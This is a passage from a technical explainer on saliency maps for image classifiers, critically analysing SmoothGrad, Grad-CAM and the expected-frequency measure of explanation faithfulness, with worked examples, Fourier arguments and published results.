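| Increase in $x$ | Actual change in $f$ | Predicted from the real slope | Predicted from the smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.020 | −0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.086 | −0.2 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 1.099 | −2 | 0.967 |

The real slope accurately predicts the effect of the smallest change but is badly wrong for the other two. I think this is the strongest argument for SmoothGrad. Someone who asks what would happen if a pixel changed noticeably may learn more from the blurred network than from the network's own gradient.

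The drawback is that very different functions can get the same explanation. SmoothGrad gives a slope of about 1 for $f$ and exactly 1 for the straight line $x$, so it can't be used to tell whether a network has the ripple. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn of this in general terms. In practice, the estimate also varies more than the formula implies. With 50 noisy copies, the average slope in this example has a standard error of about 0.3, much larger than the width of the band from 0.97 to 1.03.

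The result also depends on $\sigma$:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Ripple multiplied by | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.835 | −1.51 | 3.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.03 | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

The choice of $\sigma$ can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose the score is $x + 0.1\sin(30y)$ and we take the gradient at $y = 0$. Without noise, the slope is 1 in $x$ and 3 in $y$, so $y$ looks three times as important. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the slope in $y$ falls to 0.033, and $x$ looks thirty times as important. The ranking switches at a noise level just below 0.05. The network is the same throughout, and a user who tries several levels may keep the one whose map looks right.

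### Why gradients emphasise high frequencies

The ripple example generalizes through Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of waves, where $\hat f(\omega)$ gives the size of the wave with frequency $\omega$. The ripple has a frequency of 30. The power spectrum is the squared size $|\hat f(\omega)|^2$ as a function of frequency.

The derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so taking a gradient multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency. A wave of height 1 and frequency 1 adds at most 1 to the slope, while the ripple, with height 0.1 and frequency 30, adds up to 3. Taking a gradient therefore acts as a high-pass filter, which strengthens fast waves relative to slow ones.

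Averaging over noisy inputs has the opposite effect. The noise shifts each wave by random amounts. A small shift hardly matters to a slow wave, but the ripple repeats every 0.21 units, and noise of 0.1 is enough to make its peaks and troughs cancel. For Gaussian noise, each wave shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. This is a low-pass filter. SmoothGrad applies both operations, which at $\sigma = 0.1$ gives these factors:

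| Frequency $\omega$ | Gradient alone | Blur alone | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.882 | 4.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.607 | 6.07 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.135 | 2.71 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.011 | 0.33 |

The combined factor peaks at $\omega = 1/\sigma$ and falls off on both sides, so SmoothGrad mainly shows a band of frequencies set by the noise level. In the earlier paper, Mehrpanah and colleagues use this to explain why different settings give inconsistent maps.

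They prove that averaging over any spread-out distribution of inputs suppresses sufficiently high frequencies. But unlike Gaussian noise, some distributions can also reverse a ripple's sign. If a method averages the slope evenly over an interval of width 0.3 around $x$, it multiplies the ripple by $\sin(4.5)/4.5$, or about −0.22, which shrinks the ripple and turns it upside down. Where the real slope is 4, the average is 0.35, and where the real slope is −2, the average is 1.65. Integrated gradients also averages evenly, along the path from the baseline to the image. The earlier paper proves that the sign of this average can depend on how much of the path it covers, so a negative value doesn't always mean that a pixel counted against the class.

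The same paper recommends squaring the gradients before averaging them, and gives a formula in which noise suppresses high frequencies in that case too. The ripple is a counterexample. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the average squared slope is about 5.5, of which the straight line accounts for 1 and the ripple for 4.5, because positive and negative deviations no longer cancel once they are squared. The derivation wrongly equates the average of the squared slopes with the squared size of a smoothed slope. The account of ordinary SmoothGrad still holds, but it doesn't extend to squared gradients, which in general aren't the gradients of a blurred network.

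### The explanation gap

To measure how far a surrogate departs from the network, Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap:

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \left\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde f(x)\right\rVert_2^2\,dx$$

The gap is the squared difference between the input gradients of the network and its surrogate, summed over the images in the data $\mathcal{X}$. The vanilla gradient has a gap of zero by definition, because its surrogate is the network itself.

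The group's two papers take different positions on whether the vanilla gradient is the right standard. The earlier one describes the gradient as biased because it exaggerates the importance of high-frequency features, and looks for ways to balance the frequency bands. The later one uses the same gradient as the reference for faithfulness. Both positions are defensible, since the gradient describes the effect of infinitesimal changes exactly but can mislead about larger ones. But a reader who accepts the earlier paper's criticism has less reason to treat every departure from the gradient as a loss of faithfulness.

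In the frequency domain, the gap becomes

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) \propto \int \omega^2\,\left|\hat f(\omega) - \hat{\tilde f}(\omega)\right|^2 d\omega$$

This follows from Parseval's theorem, which says that a function's total squared size equals the sum of the squared sizes of its waves. When we compare slopes, each wave in the difference between $f$ and $\tilde f$ is therefore weighted by the square of its frequency. In the ripple example, the squared difference between the two functions averages 0.0049, while the squared difference between their slopes averages 4.4, exactly $30^2 = 900$ times larger. Two functions can therefore agree closely on every score and still have a large explanation gap.

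Parseval's theorem applies to an integral over all possible inputs, and real images are a tiny fraction of those. The frequency form is therefore best read as an explanation of what makes the gap large, not as a way to calculate it.

For SmoothGrad, the difference between the network and its surrogate at each frequency is $\hat f(\omega)\,(1 - e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2})$. The factor in brackets is close to 0 at low frequencies and close to 1 at high ones, so nearly all of the difference comes from high frequencies. Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that surrogates in general agree with the network at low frequencies, but the definition of a surrogate does not guarantee this. A surrogate that gave a feature the wrong overall weight would be wrong at low frequencies too.

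### From the network's frequencies to the grain in a map

So far, frequency has described how quickly the score changes as pixel values change. The grain in a map is a matter of how quickly the map changes from one pixel to the next. These are different quantities, and two simple cases separate them:

- A linear classifier with weights that alternate between 1 and −1 like a chessboard has no ripple at all, but its gradient is as grainy as a map can be. SmoothGrad leaves the map unchanged, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere.
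- A classifier that adds up $0.1\sin(30x_i)$ over all pixels $x_i$ has a strong ripple. On a uniformly grey image, however, every pixel has the same slope, so the gradient map is perfectly flat.

Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two kinds of frequency in their Theorem 1. Informally, it applies to trained networks on data whose neighbouring features are strongly correlated, as pixels in photographs are. It states that the tail of the network's power spectrum, meaning how slowly its power dies away at high frequencies, has the same decay as the tail of the spatial power spectrum of its input gradient. A network with sharper transitions should therefore have a grainier gradient. The proof works roughly as follows:

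1. It replaces the network with a weighted sum of similarities to the training images, $f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i\, k(x, x_i)$. The function $k$, called a kernel, measures how similar two images are. The theory of the neural tangent kernel gives such a description of idealised, extremely wide networks.
2. For ReLU networks, earlier work found this kernel to be close to the Laplace kernel, which falls as $e^{-d}$ with the distance $d$ between two inputs. The Laplace kernel has a sharp point at zero distance, where its slope jumps from positive to negative.
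3. Keep a single training image and compare it with the image to be explained, moving along a line across both. Wherever their brightness curves cross, the difference between them passes through zero, and the gradient jumps.
4. Close to the crossing, the difference is approximately proportional to position. A step across the picture then acts like a change in pixel value, up to a constant factor, so the two spectra die away at the same rate.

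The last step depends on pixels being correlated, because the difference between two images of random static wouldn't be even roughly linear. The authors acknowledge that they have no proof that the features a network learns are as smooth across the image as the pixels are, and that their assumption leaves out sharp changes such as edges. Leaving out edges is a problem because they suspect that reliance on edges causes a jump at the highest frequencies in some of their measured spectra. They also acknowledge that the theorem applies only to the tail and may fail at low frequencies.

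The theorem predicts that rounding the ReLU's bend at zero makes a network's gradients smoother. Among trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends, those with rounder bends did have smoother gradients on average. This is useful evidence about those networks, even if one doubts the kernel approximation.

To put a number on graininess, they define the expected frequency (EF) of a map $e$:

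$$\mathrm{EF}(e) = \int \omega\, S_e(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Here $S_e(\omega)$ is the spatial power spectrum of the map, averaged over all directions and scaled to add up to 1. If half of a map's power were at 2 waves per image width and the other half at 40, its EF would be 21. Before the calculation, they replace each pixel's value with its rank within the map, so that a few huge gradients can't dominate the result.

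The change in expected frequency then serves as a proxy for the explanation gap:

$$\Delta\mathrm{EF}(e) = \left|\,\mathrm{EF}(\nabla f) - \mathrm{EF}(e)\,\right|$$

A proxy is necessary because the surrogate is implicit in most explanation methods. SmoothGrad is an exception: its map is the gradient of its surrogate, so its gap can be estimated by subtracting the map from the vanilla gradient and squaring the difference.

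The support for the proxy is weak. The derivation assumes a Laplace kernel and shows that the gap and $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ depend in the same way on the kernel's width $b$. Both shrink like $1/b$ when the kernel is very wide and like $b$ when it is very narrow. This is a reason to expect the two to rise and fall together as a network becomes sharper or smoother. But the paper uses $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ to rank different explanation methods on the same network, and the derivation doesn't show that it ranks them correctly.

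EF also does not depend on position. If every highlight in a map moved from the dog to the sky beside it, the power spectrum would stay the same, apart from effects at the border. A map with its highlights in the wrong place can therefore have a $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ of zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage. It is an advantage for measuring grain, but a measure of faithfulness should change when a highlight moves to the wrong object.

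### Grad-CAM's implied surrogate

The paper describes Grad-CAM as a method that builds its surrogate from a sub-network, but doesn't write the surrogate out. The following derivation is not from the paper and needs only the definition of Grad-CAM.

Keep the network up to the chosen feature maps and discard the head. In its place, put a sum over all cells, multiplied by Grad-CAM's global weights:

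$$\tilde y^c = \sum_k \alpha^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The new head is linear and has no bias, so its score is exactly the sum of one contribution from each cell. The contribution of cell $(i,j)$ is $\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}$, which is the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. Grad-CAM is therefore perfectly faithful to a network with this head.

The surrogate uses only the total of each feature map, so its score depends on how much of a feature is present but not on where it is. In the first two-by-two example in the section on averaging, the global weight is 0.25 and the activations add up to 8, so the surrogate's score is 2, while the network's is 6. If the strongest activation moves from the top-left cell to the top-right one, the network's score drops to −2, but the surrogate's stays at 2.

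Adding a constant of 4 to the surrogate would make it match the network's score for the original image. This would fit Selvaraju and colleagues' description of the global weights as a partial linearisation, since a linear approximation normally includes a constant. The map would stay the same, but no cell would account for the added 4, even though every point of the real score comes from some cell.

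In one sense, Grad-CAM chooses a good surrogate. If every cell of a feature map must have the same weight, the average of the real gradients at those cells is the weight that minimizes the total squared error from them, and this is the weight Grad-CAM uses. In the two-by-two example, its squared errors add up to 4.75. XGrad-CAM's weight of 0.75 reproduces the score of 6, but its squared errors add up to 5.75.

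The surrogate can give the same score as the network and still have a different explanation. In the two-dog example, where the head had no connection to the bottom cell, the global weight was 1, so the surrogate scores $5 + 0 + 5 = 10$, exactly the network's score. But half of the surrogate's score comes from the second dog, which has no effect on the network's score. The highlight on that dog therefore describes the surrogate correctly, even though it is false for the network.

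If the head is nonlinear, the gradients depend on the image, so Grad-CAM has a different surrogate for each image, with the channel weights fixed at their values for that image. SmoothGrad uses the same blurred network for every image. The explanation gap assumes a single surrogate for the whole dataset, so it would need adjusting to apply to Grad-CAM on a network such as VGG.

### Where the analogy with SmoothGrad fails

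On a network with the CAM head (global average pooling and one linear layer), Grad-CAM's weights at the last convolutional layer match the network's own, so the surrogate's score equals the class score, apart from the bias. A standard ResNet-50 has this head, so Grad-CAM at its last convolutional layer doesn't explain a different function. The surrogate and the network have the same gradient with respect to the pixels, and the explanation gap, calculated from its definition, is zero.

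Yet the paper's proxy gives Grad-CAM the largest gap of all the methods tested on ResNet-50. The two disagree because the proxy treats the Grad-CAM map as if it were the input gradient of a surrogate. The real input gradient of this surrogate is

$$\nabla_x\,\tilde y^c = \sum_k \alpha^c_k \sum_{i,j} \nabla_x A^k_{ij}$$

On ResNet-50 this is the vanilla gradient, including its noise. Grad-CAM never calculates it. The heatmap is smooth because Grad-CAM enlarges a 7×7 grid of numbers, and it would be just as smooth if the network's output rippled strongly with small changes in the input.

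The Fourier argument applies to Grad-CAM only by analogy, because SmoothGrad averages input gradients over many versions of an image, while Grad-CAM averages gradients at different cells for a single image. In the earlier paper, Mehrpanah and colleagues left Grad-CAM out of their analysis for a related reason. They classed it among methods that perturb the function instead of the input, and deferred those to future work.

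The analogy with SmoothGrad partly holds, because Grad-CAM contains two low-pass filters. Averaging a grid of gradients keeps only the mean, which is the zero-frequency part, and enlarging the coarse map to full size gives a result without fine detail. But these filters act across positions in the picture, whereas SmoothGrad's noise acts across pixel values. The averaging also smooths only the weights, which Grad-CAM then multiplies by unsmoothed activations.

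## How large is the gap between the smooth map and the network's own gradient?

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the expected frequency (EF), or graininess, of the maps from seven explanation methods. They use each method's change in EF from the vanilla gradient as a proxy for the explanation gap. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has by far the largest change, with an EF half that of the gradient. It is hard to say how much of that change is a loss of faithfulness, because enlarging a coarse grid lowers EF whatever the grid contains.

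### Seven methods on three networks

Each figure below is an average over 1,000 images, with pixel values converted to ranks. Two of the networks came pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-50 and ViT-B16, a vision transformer. The third is a small convolutional network with ReLUs, which Mehrpanah and colleagues trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the EF in the paper's scaled units, with the change from the vanilla gradient in brackets:

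| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B16 | Small ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | .263 (.000) | .222 (.000) | .390 (.000) |
| SmoothGrad | .247 (.017) | .221 (.001) | .286 (.104) |
| Integrated gradients | .253 (.010) | .221 (.001) | .396 (.007) |
| Guided Backpropagation | .294 (.031) | .222 (.000) | .300 (.090) |
| DeepLIFT | .254 (.009) | .224 (.003) | .394 (.005) |
| LRP | .282 (.019) | undefined | .394 (.005) |
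| Grad-CAM | .133 (.130) | .181 (.041) | .293 (.097) |

(DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. Some changes differ by .001 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's change is more than four times the next largest and nearly eight times SmoothGrad's. On the transformer, it is much smaller, at .041, but still the largest of any method. On the small network, it is .097, slightly below SmoothGrad's .104. Grad-CAM therefore introduces the largest gap on the two ImageNet networks but not on the small one, although a caption in the paper describes its gap as consistently the largest.

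SmoothGrad lowers the gradient's EF by 27% on the small network, 6% on ResNet-50 and almost nothing on the transformer. This fits the idea that blurring matters most when the network has sharp transitions, but the networks also differ in many other ways. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that gaps on different datasets aren't directly comparable, and that their theory may not strictly apply to all of these architectures.

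A large change doesn't always mean that a method smoothed the map, because the measure takes the absolute difference. Guided Backpropagation made the maps grainier on ResNet-50 and smoother on the small network, and both count as a gap. Its change on the transformer was zero because the method alters the backward pass only at ReLUs. This transformer uses a different activation function, GELU, so the result is the vanilla gradient.

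### What enlargement alone does to EF

Grad-CAM's map for ResNet-50 starts as a 7 by 7 grid. To see what enlargement does by itself, fill the cells with independent random numbers that have nothing to do with any network. With bilinear enlargement, the power along one row of the picture at $F$ waves per image width is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sin(\pi F/7)}{\pi F/7}\right)^4$$

About 99.7% of this power lies below 7 waves per image width, while a row of 224 pixels can hold up to 112. The average frequency depends on how many random numbers there are and how the software spreads them over the row:

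| Random numbers per row | Method of filling 224 pixels | Average frequency (waves per image width) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | one number per pixel | 56 |
| 14 | bilinear enlargement | 2.9 |
| 7 | each number copied to 32 pixels | 4.1 |
| 7 | bilinear enlargement | 1.5 |

These figures ignore the image border and the conversion to ranks, so they aren't on the same scale as the paper's EF values. They still show that a map enlarged from 49 numbers will have a low EF even if the numbers are meaningless. The same is true if the numbers are exactly right up to a scale factor, as Grad-CAM's are on a standard ResNet-50 before the ReLU.

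The average frequency also depends on how the map is enlarged. Copying each value across its square leaves sharp edges between squares, and the average frequency is almost three times as high as with bilinear enlargement. Drawing the same 49 numbers as blocks could therefore bring Grad-CAM's EF closer to the gradient's without making the explanation any more faithful.

Differences in grid size may explain part of the pattern across networks. A transformer with patches of 16 pixels has a 14 by 14 grid, and Grad-CAM's EF is higher on it than on ResNet-50. The small network has five layers, so its last grid may be finer still, which would help explain its EF of .293. Comparing Grad-CAM with a random grid of the same size on each network would show how much of the difference comes from the grid alone.

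The conversion to ranks can also exaggerate tiny differences between gradients. Suppose that 5,000 pixels on a dog have large gradients and the other 45,176, in the background, have tiny, random ones. The background then fills the lowest 90% of the ranks, so differences too small to matter can dominate the spectrum. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion is very sensitive to small variations in the gradient, and they average over 1,000 images to reduce the effect. Averaging makes the EF more stable, but the background still contributes most of the ranks in every image.

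### Maps that disagree but have the same EF

Reversing a map leaves its EF unchanged, as does shifting or rotating it. If we scale the ranks of a gradient map to run from 0 to 1 and replace each rank $r$ with $1-r$, the most important pixel becomes the least important. Each wave in the map changes sign but keeps its height, and the power spectrum depends only on height. The reversed map therefore has the same EF as the gradient, even though it puts every pair of pixels in the wrong order.

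For the same reason, the small changes for integrated gradients don't show that its maps agree with the gradient. With a black baseline, the method gives every black pixel a value of zero, whatever the gradient is there. Two maps can differ in this way and still be about equally grainy.

Mehrpanah and colleagues say that the change in EF can correlate highly with a direct comparison of pixels. That may be true for methods that mostly blur the gradient, but the reversed map is a reason to also compare the pixels directly. This would take little extra work, since anyone who calculates the change in EF already has both maps.

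Some maps are also not the gradient of any smoothed network. The signed version of SmoothGrad is, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this is no longer true if the method averages absolute values. In the earlier ripple example, where the slope was $1 + 3\cos(30x)$, the signed average at a noise level of 0.1 is about 1 and the absolute average is about 2. The change in EF can be computed for either version, but the explanation gap applies only to the signed one, because it compares the network's gradient with a surrogate's.

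### Is the local gradient the right reference?

The measure uses the vanilla gradient as its reference, so the scores are meaningful only to the extent that an explanation should match the effect of infinitesimal changes to the input.

Saturation is one reason to doubt this. In the earlier single-cell example, integrated gradients recovered the feature's full effect and the vanilla gradient gave zero, yet the explanation gap would count the vanilla gradient as perfect. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) also criticises the gradient for saturation, but its own method keeps the high frequencies and perturbs the coarse and fine parts of the image separately.

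A second objection concerns changes of a realistic size. For a small change $\varepsilon$ to the image, the gradient predicts

$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

In *Saliency strikes back*, the researchers removed high frequencies from the gradient and measured how much worse this prediction became. The error stayed very close to that of the full gradient, while control gradients made of zeros, shuffled pixels or random noise did worse. They concluded that the high frequencies carry no information and can be treated as noise.

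This conclusion goes further than the test supports. The product $\varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$ splits into a separate term for each frequency, so the fine detail in the gradient matters only if the change to the image also has fine detail. Brightening one side of a photograph adds almost no fine detail, so a filtered gradient will predict its effect about as well as the full one. But a change to a single pixel contains every frequency equally, and its predicted effect is proportional to the gradient at that pixel, which filtering may have altered completely.

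The same researchers found a similar rise in high frequencies at the max-pooling steps of an untrained ResNet-50. The grain in that network can't reflect anything it learned about images. It could still describe the network's function correctly, because max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each group and the output doesn't respond to small changes in the rest. The grain could be both an artefact of the architecture and a real sensitivity, since the architecture is part of what the network computes.

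Filtering also raised the vanilla gradient's score from .18 to .28 on a test that inserts and deletes pixels in order of importance, where Grad-CAM scored .31. An improvement was likely, because the researchers had chosen the cut-off frequency to maximise this score on other images. Filtering hardly changed the result, from .40 to .39, on another test, which relates a map's values to the fall in the network's score when random sets of pixels are removed. The researchers attribute this to a bias in that test towards grainy maps.

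Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, have a more specific objection for vision transformers. They write each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input, plus a bias: $F(X) = L(X)X + B$. By the product rule, a small change $\Delta$ to the input changes the output by

$$L(X)\,\Delta + \big(DL(X)[\Delta]\big)\,X$$

The first term is what the layer currently does to its input. The second comes from the change in the matrix, and it can be large and erratic even when the matrix varies little. Suppose a layer has one input and the multiplier $1 + 0.1\sin(30x)$. Near $x = 1$, the multiplier stays between 0.9 and 1.1, but the second term ranges from about −3 to 3 and dominates the gradient. Wróbel and colleagues keep only the first term because they want to explain how the network produced a particular prediction, not how it responds to infinitesimal changes.

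This is a good reason not to use the full gradient as the reference for a transformer, where attention weights depend on the image, but it doesn't apply to a ReLU network such as ResNet-50. A ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1, and a small enough change to the input leaves that multiplier the same unless the input is exactly 0. Max-pooling behaves the same way. The second term is therefore zero for almost every image, and all the grain in the gradient comes from the first.

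Even for transformers, DAVE smooths what remains. It averages over small rotations and other spatial shifts to remove patterns caused by the patch grid, then over noisy copies of the image. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a path from the baseline to the image that adds coarse structure first and fine detail last, to limit how much high-frequency noise builds up in the map. Both methods treat at least some fine detail as noise.

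Mehrpanah and colleagues reply that the grain reflects the network's reliance on fine detail. They cite an attack that fools networks by changing a single pixel. Their main evidence is that networks with sharper ReLUs had grainier gradients, on average, on each of four datasets, with ten training runs per setting. If the grain were unrelated to the function the network computes, changing only the activation function shouldn't have affected it so consistently. They also warn that suppressing high frequencies may hide behaviour in ways that are hard to quantify.

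The evidence supports them on the narrower question of whether the grain describes something about the network. Whether an explanation should include the grain depends on what the user needs to know. Someone worried about adversarial noise needs to see the network's sensitivity to tiny changes, which a smooth map hides. A radiologist who wants to know whether a classifier used the lung or the heart is asking about much larger changes, for which the gradient may be a poor guide. Neither user can get the answer from a change in EF.

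### Softening the ReLU

Instead of smoothing the map, a designer can smooth the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with SoftPlus, which rounds off its bend:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

As $\beta$ grows, the curve approaches the ReLU. At $\beta = 0.9$, the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as $x$ goes from −2.4 to 2.4, whereas a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$.

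SoftPlus gives the average output of a ReLU when random noise disturbs its input. At $\beta = 0.9$, the noise has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of about 2, so each unit applies a blur similar in form to SmoothGrad's. Unlike SmoothGrad, which blurs a finished network to explain it, SoftPlus is present during training, so the weights adapt to it and the network uses the smooth function to make its predictions.

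The effect on EF was large. These are the results for the small Imagenette network, again with the change from each network's own gradient in brackets:

| Method | ReLU | SoftPlus, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | .390 (.000) | .202 (.000) |
| SmoothGrad | .286 (.104) | .196 (.005) |
| Grad-CAM | .293 (.097) | .177 (.025) |

Softening the network cuts the vanilla gradient's EF by almost half, with no explanation gap because no surrogate is involved. By this measure, the softened network's gradient is smoother than the ReLU network's Grad-CAM map, so SmoothGrad has little left to remove. Grad-CAM still has the largest change of any method on the softened network, perhaps only because its grid is coarse.

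The gap is zero only for the softened network. Someone who already uses a ReLU network can't explain it with the softened network's gradient, because the two are trained separately and may rely on different features.

Softening also reduces accuracy, an effect the main comparison was designed to exclude. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette once a network reached 60% validation accuracy, to compare networks with similar performance. The caps were 70% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for Fashion-MNIST, two datasets of small images. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the activation function. But 60% is low for ten easily distinguished classes, and the comparison can't show how much accuracy a fully trained classifier would lose from softening.

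When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the cap and trained for about 200 epochs (passes through the training data), the softer networks ended with lower validation accuracy. The researchers expected this, because softer networks are less able to learn fine detail. The choice of initial weights may also have contributed. The researchers note that good initialisation schemes exist for ReLU networks, so better schemes for SoftPlus might recover some of the accuracy.

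Without the cap, sharper activations still gave grainier gradients, but the trend was less clear. One possible reason is that $\beta$ doesn't limit a network's sharpness by itself. For any positive $k$,

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{SoftPlus}(kx;\beta) = \mathrm{SoftPlus}(x;k\beta)$$

A network can therefore make a soft activation behave like a sharper one by using larger weights before it and smaller ones after it. With $k = 10$, a unit with $\beta = 0.9$ behaves like one with $\beta = 9$. Longer training gives the weights more time to grow, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

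Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, generally added a good deal of high-frequency power to the gradient, so a designer who wants smoother gradients would have to consider it as well as the activation function. Depth had little effect, and Gaussian noise in the training images had a negligible one. Shortcut connections added a little high-frequency power, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that they preserve some correlation between neighbouring gradients.

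### Replacing the layers that cause checkerboards

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, tried a more limited change to existing networks. They wanted detailed maps from hidden layers of tumour detectors, but the gradients there contained a checkerboard pattern caused by convolutions with a stride of 2, which move two positions at a time. Suppose such a layer has a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each input position meets only one weight, so if the gradient at every output is 1, one input position in four gets a gradient of −1 and the others get 1.

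They replaced each of these layers, except the first, with an ordinary convolution, bilinear downsampling and a second ordinary convolution. They trained each replacement to reproduce the original layer's output and left the rest of the network unchanged. The resulting surrogate is a complete network that a user can run and test, unlike Grad-CAM's implied surrogate.

Its predictions were close to the original's. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.15% to 76.05%, and ResNet-34's from 73.29% to 73.12%. The probabilities changed more than the accuracy suggests. For ResNet-50, the absolute differences in probability, summed over all classes, averaged 0.089 per image.

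Herdt and colleagues measured noise using total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a map. For gradient maps at hidden layers, the replacement reduced total variation by 31.5% on average, and by 18.2% to 58.0% depending on the network and layer. They had already applied SmoothGrad to both networks' maps, so the replacement removed noise that SmoothGrad had left.

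They also tried altering only the backward pass. This needed no training and gave even smoother maps, but they couldn't be sure that the maps explained the original network. When they made the matching change to the forward pass, ResNet-34's accuracy fell by 20 points. So when a method modifies only the backward pass, the function that matches its smoother gradient can be a much worse classifier than the original network.

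Close predictions don't guarantee close gradients, as the ripple example showed. Herdt and colleagues leave to future work whether the surrogate's maps explain the original model. They could measure the explanation gap directly by subtracting one network's input gradients from the other's, since both networks are available. A user can also avoid the question by using the surrogate as the classifier. This would lower ResNet-50's accuracy by just a tenth of a percentage point, but the surrogate removes only one source of grain.

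### Adversarial training and smoothed feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined smoothing inside the network with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to make it fail. They began with a model that has a single layer, $f(x) = H(w^T x)$. Its gradient can change between two nearby images $x$ and $x'$ by at most

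$$\max|H''| \; \lVert w\rVert^2 \; \lVert x'-x\rVert$$

This bound also helps explain the effect of softening the ReLU. The second derivative of SoftPlus is at most $\beta/4$, or 0.225 at $\beta = 0.9$, while that of a ReLU is unbounded at its bend. The factor $\lVert w\rVert^2$ again shows that large weights can cancel the benefit. The bound only motivates the method, because it doesn't cover deep networks.

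Their smoothing block comes after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each feature map $A$ with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with a learned 1 by 1 convolution and adds the result to the original:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(A^{\text{smooth}})$$

Since the original map also passes through unchanged, the block doesn't force the network to discard fine detail. The learned weights could even subtract the blurred copy and sharpen the map. Whether the block smooths the map therefore depends on those weights.

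They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial training with the block. The instability score in the table measures how much the vanilla gradient map changes relative to the change in the network's output, so lower is better:

| Result | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Imagenette (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
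| Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Instability on Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Instability on CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability on Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |

Most of the accuracy loss comes from adversarial training, which also makes the networks harder to attack. The smoothing block lowers accuracy by another 4.2 points on Imagenette but doesn't lower it on the other two datasets. It removes some of the instability that adversarial training introduced, but the ordinary network still has the lowest instability score on all three datasets. The maps did become more stable when the researchers added noise to the images, and smoothing strengthened that effect.

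Bhusal and colleagues didn't measure EF, so their results don't show how far these networks would narrow the gap between Grad-CAM and the gradient. On a faithfulness test that removes important pixels, the vanilla gradient scored 0.13 on Imagenette with ordinary or adversarial training and 0.19 with the smoothing block. This suggests that the smoother maps still identify influential pixels, although the score for integrated gradients fell slightly when they added the block, from 0.40 to 0.38.

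They also showed vanilla gradient maps from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether each map made them trust the classification. The average rating was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. On these two datasets, the networks whose maps scored higher were about ten percentage points less accurate.

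## Why do common tests rate Grad-CAM well?

Grad-CAM has done well on many tests that researchers use to compare explanation methods, despite the distortions described so far. Some of these tests can't detect false highlights even in principle, and Grad-CAM does badly on the test that detects them most directly.

### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if random numbers replace the network's learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights one layer at a time, from the top layer down, until the whole network was random. After each step, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. A method whose map hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned.

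Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps looked the same however much of the network was randomised. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so the network could only memorise them. Grad-CAM's maps changed in this test too and became more disconnected.

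Whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the similarity measure. One of the test's measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because the final ReLU can leave much of a Grad-CAM map blank, and SSIM counts a patch that is blank in both maps as a perfect match.

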